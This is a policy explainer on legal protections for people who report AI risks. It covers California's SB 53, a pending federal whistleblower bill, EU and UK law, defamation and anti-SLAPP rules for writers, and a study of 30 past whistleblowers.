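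Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Three months earlier, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by experts Newsom had asked for advice, recommended clear protections for whistleblowers and outside evaluators. The law applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, listed OpenAI and xAI as the only companies publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, though others have probably passed it since with newer models.

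These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and make no materially false statements about such risks. Any employee who reasonably believes that the company has broken one of these duties can report it under California's general whistleblower statute. If a company skips a safety test that it promised in its framework, an engineer there can now report a breach of law, whereas in 2024 the company would probably have broken only its own promise.

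When a danger breaks no law, SB 53 protects only a "covered employee" who reports it. The statute, as reproduced by the legal publisher FindLaw, defines this as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a theft of model weights that causes damage and a loss of control that injures someone. LawAI thinks the definition might include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. Courts may have to decide, so an engineer deciding now whether to report may not know if they are protected.

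The danger must also be that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. As LawAI points out, an attack that a person directed the model to carry out would not count, however large. Hundreds of deaths in separate incidents would not count either. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, can cover a serious danger to one person.

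Early drafts of the law protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the final amendment removed everyone except employees responsible for these risks. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to San Francisco Public Press, which published the article. Developers hire some of them to search models for dangerous abilities, so the person who finds a danger may have no protection. LawAI sees one advantage in the narrower wording, since people who work on these risks will make better-informed reports. That seems to justify giving their reports more weight, but not letting a company punish a contractor for reporting a danger.

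A covered employee may report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. The law does not cover reports to journalists, the public or external evaluators, and it is unclear whether members of Congress count as a federal authority. It also does not protect evaluators who make reports themselves, although the experts recommended that it should.

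Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally and monthly updates on the company's response. According to the statute's text on FindLaw, the company must share these reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except those accused in them. If an employee reported that the chief executive had threatened someone for asking about a skipped safety test, the other directors should hear about the test within about three months.

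The company may still try to work out who made the report. LawAI also noticed that an employee may use the channel if she honestly believes there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation applies only if she also has reasonable cause to believe it. If she sincerely but carelessly misreads a test result, and her managers discover who she is, she may have no claim under SB 53.

An employee who sues must show that her report probably contributed to her punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. If the developer says it punished her for breaking a rule, but she says it was for her criticism, the developer loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. A judge can also order the developer to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether her treatment would frighten her colleagues.

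The state can fine a developer at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Fines for other violations of SB 53 can reach $1 million. A lawsuit could cost a company more, but the section on retaliation mentions lawyers' fees and court orders without mentioning damages. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts further litigation over this omission. LawAI believes whistleblowers could get damages, and the section does preserve remedies in other laws.

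The Attorney General must begin publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports by 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The summaries may give outsiders some idea of how many people use the law, but the reports themselves are exempt from public-records requests under the California Legislature's *SB 53*.

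### The federal bill

Congress has usually protected whistleblowers one industry at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* traces this approach back to a 1978 law for nuclear workers. Sayidali and colleagues note that the laws for finance came only after the Enron scandal and the 2008 crash, and argue that Congress does not need to wait for a similar disaster in AI.

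Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Congress on 15 May 2025, a year after the dispute over OpenAI's exit contracts. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a breach of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Federal whistleblower law for government employees has used similar wording for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues say that courts have not read it to require a catastrophe.

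A worker could go to a regulator, the police, a member of Congress or someone with authority inside the company. If the employer retaliated, she could complain to the Labor Department, and ask for a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, compensation and double her lost pay. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

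Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) judge in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill already meets most of the requirements of strong whistleblower law. They propose amendments in five areas, including who is covered and what those people can report. The bill's definitions leave some gaps. It defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, so a developer that pushed a METR employee off a project might not count as her employer. A worker who reported a breach of SB 53 would not be protected unless it also involved a breach of federal law, a security lapse or a serious danger. The bill doesn't protect people who go to the press.

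The bill had not become law by early December 2026. It went to the Senate's health and labour committee, whose chairman received a letter of support from 22 groups, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Members were still negotiating the defence bill on 3 December, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). This Congress ends in early January, and supporters will have to reintroduce anything it has not passed by then.

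Other proposals could weaken California's law. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft from June, included a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. But it would also have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its two lead sponsors then introduced the FRONTIER Act, which went to House committees on 23 July (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)).

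The blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* criticises the FRONTIER Act for dropping the whistleblower section while overriding state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports in California, New York and Illinois. If the post is right, California's safety staff might keep their protection for reporting catastrophic risks, but they could no longer report a company for breaking its state-mandated framework, because the state could no longer require one.

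### Europe

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, volunteers, unpaid trainees, former staff and job applicants. It also protects a whistleblower's relatives if they could suffer at work because of the report. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect relatives, even though couples in the Bay Area often both work in AI.

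The EU Whistleblower Directive requires employers with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. Unlike California's SB 53, the directive sometimes protects people who go public, for example if they reported to the authorities and nobody acted in time, or if they have good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger. Each member state implements the directive through its own law, so the details vary.

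The directive covers only breaches of certain EU laws, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Leaving such a risk unaddressed may therefore breach EU law even if it is lawful in California. An employee in Dublin or Paris could report the breach to the EU's AI Office, which opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. An employee in San Francisco could write to the same office, but would struggle to hold an American employer to a European ban on retaliation.

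Britain is outside the EU and has its own law, passed in 1998. It protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law, so it could help staff at Google DeepMind in London.

### The rules that matter to a small nonprofit

California's general whistleblower statute applies to a five-person nonprofit as well as to OpenAI. An employer may not retaliate against an employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The statute could protect an employee who discloses unpaid wages or a fraudulent grant report. The fine for retaliation, up to $10,000, would hurt a small nonprofit much more than a frontier developer.

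The statute does not cover contractors or conduct that is unkind but legal. Its list of recipients also leaves out funders and CEA's Community Health team, the two places where many people in this field would go first. An employee who believes that her director stole from a grant has stronger legal protection if she tells the Attorney General, who supervises charities in California, than if she tells only the donor.

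State law also limits secrecy. Employers may not forbid staff to discuss their pay or working conditions, although they can protect trade secrets. Since 2022, a severance agreement cannot stop someone from describing harassment, discrimination or other workplace conduct that they reasonably believe was unlawful. The employer must state this in the agreement and give the employee at least five business days to consult a lawyer. When someone settles a harassment claim they have filed in court or with a state agency, the agreement can keep the amount paid confidential, but not the facts of the claim. A nonprofit can still pay a departing employee not to discuss lawful conduct, such as a director's rudeness, disorganisation or mistaken views about AI.

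People who give references have more protection than many of them realise. California has a qualified privilege for statements made without malice to someone with a legitimate interest in hearing them. It covers former employers who answer questions about a job applicant based on credible evidence, and it lets them say whether they would rehire the applicant. Speakers can be wrong and still be protected, but they lose the privilege if they speak out of ill will or without reasonable grounds for believing what they say.

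The same privilege can cover a former employee who answers a funder's questions about a founder. It is harder to rely on for an unprompted warning in a group chat, where many readers have no decision to make about the founder. A cautious person could tell a funder only that she used to work for the founder and is willing to answer questions, and wait to be asked before describing what she saw. The law also limits how employers can retaliate. In California it is a crime to use misrepresentation to stop a former employee from getting a job, and the employee can sue for triple damages.

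### A researcher who fears a lawful catastrophe

A researcher on a San Francisco developer's biosecurity team concludes that a model due out next week could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The company has followed its published framework, which includes no test for this, so she cannot point to a broken law. She is probably a covered employee, and SB 53 covers help with a biological weapon. If she has reasonable grounds to expect more than 50 casualties, she can call the Attorney General's hotline. If the company then dismisses her, it may have to prove it had an independent reason.

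She would lose that protection if she posted the results online or sent them only to a friend at METR. A contractor who ran the same test would not have it at all. If a colleague feared that the model would encourage suicidal users in separate incidents, this would not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, although the federal bill might cover both him and the contractor.

The law may also protect her job without stopping the release. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. If the company has made materially false statements about the model's risks, she should report those too, because they would give the state a violation to act on.

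### An unpaid intern at a research nonprofit

An intern works without pay for 12 weeks at an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley. The director shouts at her and says that nobody in the field will hire her if she complains. SB 53 does not protect her, because the nonprofit trains no frontier models. The federal bill would cover her only if the nonprofit compensated her in some way. Free housing might count, but the director's cruelty would still not be an AI violation.

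Her best claim may be for unpaid wages. If the nonprofit used her as an ordinary worker and gave her little training, the law may treat her as an employee who should have received the minimum wage, though charities have more freedom than companies to use volunteers. At $20 an hour, twelve 40-hour weeks come to $9,600. As an employee, she could also use the general whistleblower statute if the director punished her for reporting the unpaid wages.

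If the director targets her because of her sex, race, religion or another protected characteristic, California's harassment law applies. It covers unpaid interns and volunteers, even if the employer has only one employee, and she has three years to complain to the state's Civil Rights Department. Since 2024, state law has also given her extra protection against defamation suits when she speaks about the harassment without malice. If the director is equally cruel to everyone, she may have no legal claim about it. Much of the mistreatment that people alleged at Leverage and Nonlinear was of this kind.

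### An outsider who publishes what former staff said

A writer might interview five former employees of a nonprofit where he has never worked and publish their claim that the director cheated them over pay. Whistleblower laws would not cover him, because the nonprofit is not his employer. His main legal risk would be a defamation suit, like the one Emerson Spartz threatened to bring over Ben Pace's post. Federal law generally protects the website that hosts the article, but not its author.

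If the director is a private person, she has to show that the accusation was false and that the writer was careless about the truth. If the court considers her a public figure in this debate, she must show that he knew it was false or had serious doubts about it. Failing to investigate is not enough to prove that, but deliberately avoiding documents that might contradict him can be evidence of it. If she offers him her payment records the day before he publishes and he chooses not to read them, a court could count that against him.

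In California, the writer can ask a judge to dismiss a weak suit early by filing an anti-SLAPP motion, named after "strategic lawsuit against public participation". He normally has 60 days to file and must show that the suit concerns speech on a public issue. A public post about how a charity treats its workers has a good chance of qualifying. If it does, the director needs evidence that would win her case if a jury believed it. Until the judge decides, she generally cannot demand the writer's messages, and if he wins the motion, she must pay his lawyers.

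The motion is less useful when the two sides disagree about the facts. If the director swears she paid everyone and produces some records, the judge does not decide who is telling the truth, and the suit may go ahead. She could then ask for the names of his sources. California lets journalists refuse to reveal sources without being in contempt of court, but it is uncertain whether this covers someone who publishes one investigation on a forum. A writer who keeps his sources secret may also be unable to prove they were right. He should tell them this before he promises confidentiality, and ask whether any would testify.

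The writer has a harder case to defend in England. The director must show that the article caused or is likely to cause serious harm to her reputation, but the writer has to prove that it was true.

### What happened to 30 earlier whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked at what whistleblowers in other industries went through. They drew 30 cases from between 1978 and 2020 at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. They spent about 90 to 180 minutes on each case, going through interviews and press reports and recording up to 58 details. Where some cases were unclear, they reported the result as a range, counting every unclear case as a no for the lower end and as a yes for the upper end.

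At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and about 80% of those insiders were mid-level employees or executives. Their average age was 45, about 70% were men, and at least half had a postgraduate degree. Most worked for organisations with more than 10,000 employees.

Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Harassment was the most common form, followed by unjust dismissal, which affected 20% to 30%. At least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43% to 57% and helped those of at least 17%.

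Half of the whistleblowers in the study first reported to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. Only four sought anonymity, and all four had it at first, but two later lost it. At least 87% seemed to have moral motives, and at least a third also had a grudge. Anger at an employer is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a report. However, the study did not sample false reports, so it cannot show how often angry people are wrong.

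The sample also can't show which methods work best, because it leaves out people whose reports achieved nothing and people who kept quiet. Whistleblowers who went outside their organisations may have succeeded because they had stronger evidence or were more persistent. Fame probably distorts the sample too. Beri and Baker think it explains much of the low rate of anonymity, because newspapers prefer a story with a named hero. With only thirty cases, even a representative sample with a 60% retaliation rate would be compatible with a true rate of about 40% to 80%.

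The cases are more relevant to the researcher at a frontier developer than to the intern or the writer, because only one of the 30 organisations was a nonprofit and only two of the whistleblowers were definitely outsiders. All the cases predate the disputes at today's AI companies.

Beri and Baker recommend a government office for AI whistleblowers that takes anonymous tips, gives advice and has enough staff. They also want it to pay whistleblowers a share of any fine, as the US securities regulator does with awards of 10% to 30%. Only four of the 30 people in their cases used a process that could have paid them, so the argument for rewards rests mainly on economic theory, experiments and the regulator's record. In 2024 the regulator received about 25,000 tips and rewarded 47 people. Sorting that many reports takes a large staff, and critics say even the regulator has too few people. Rewards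 would make little difference to the intern in Berkeley, since a nonprofit that owes her $9,600 is unlikely to pay a large fine.
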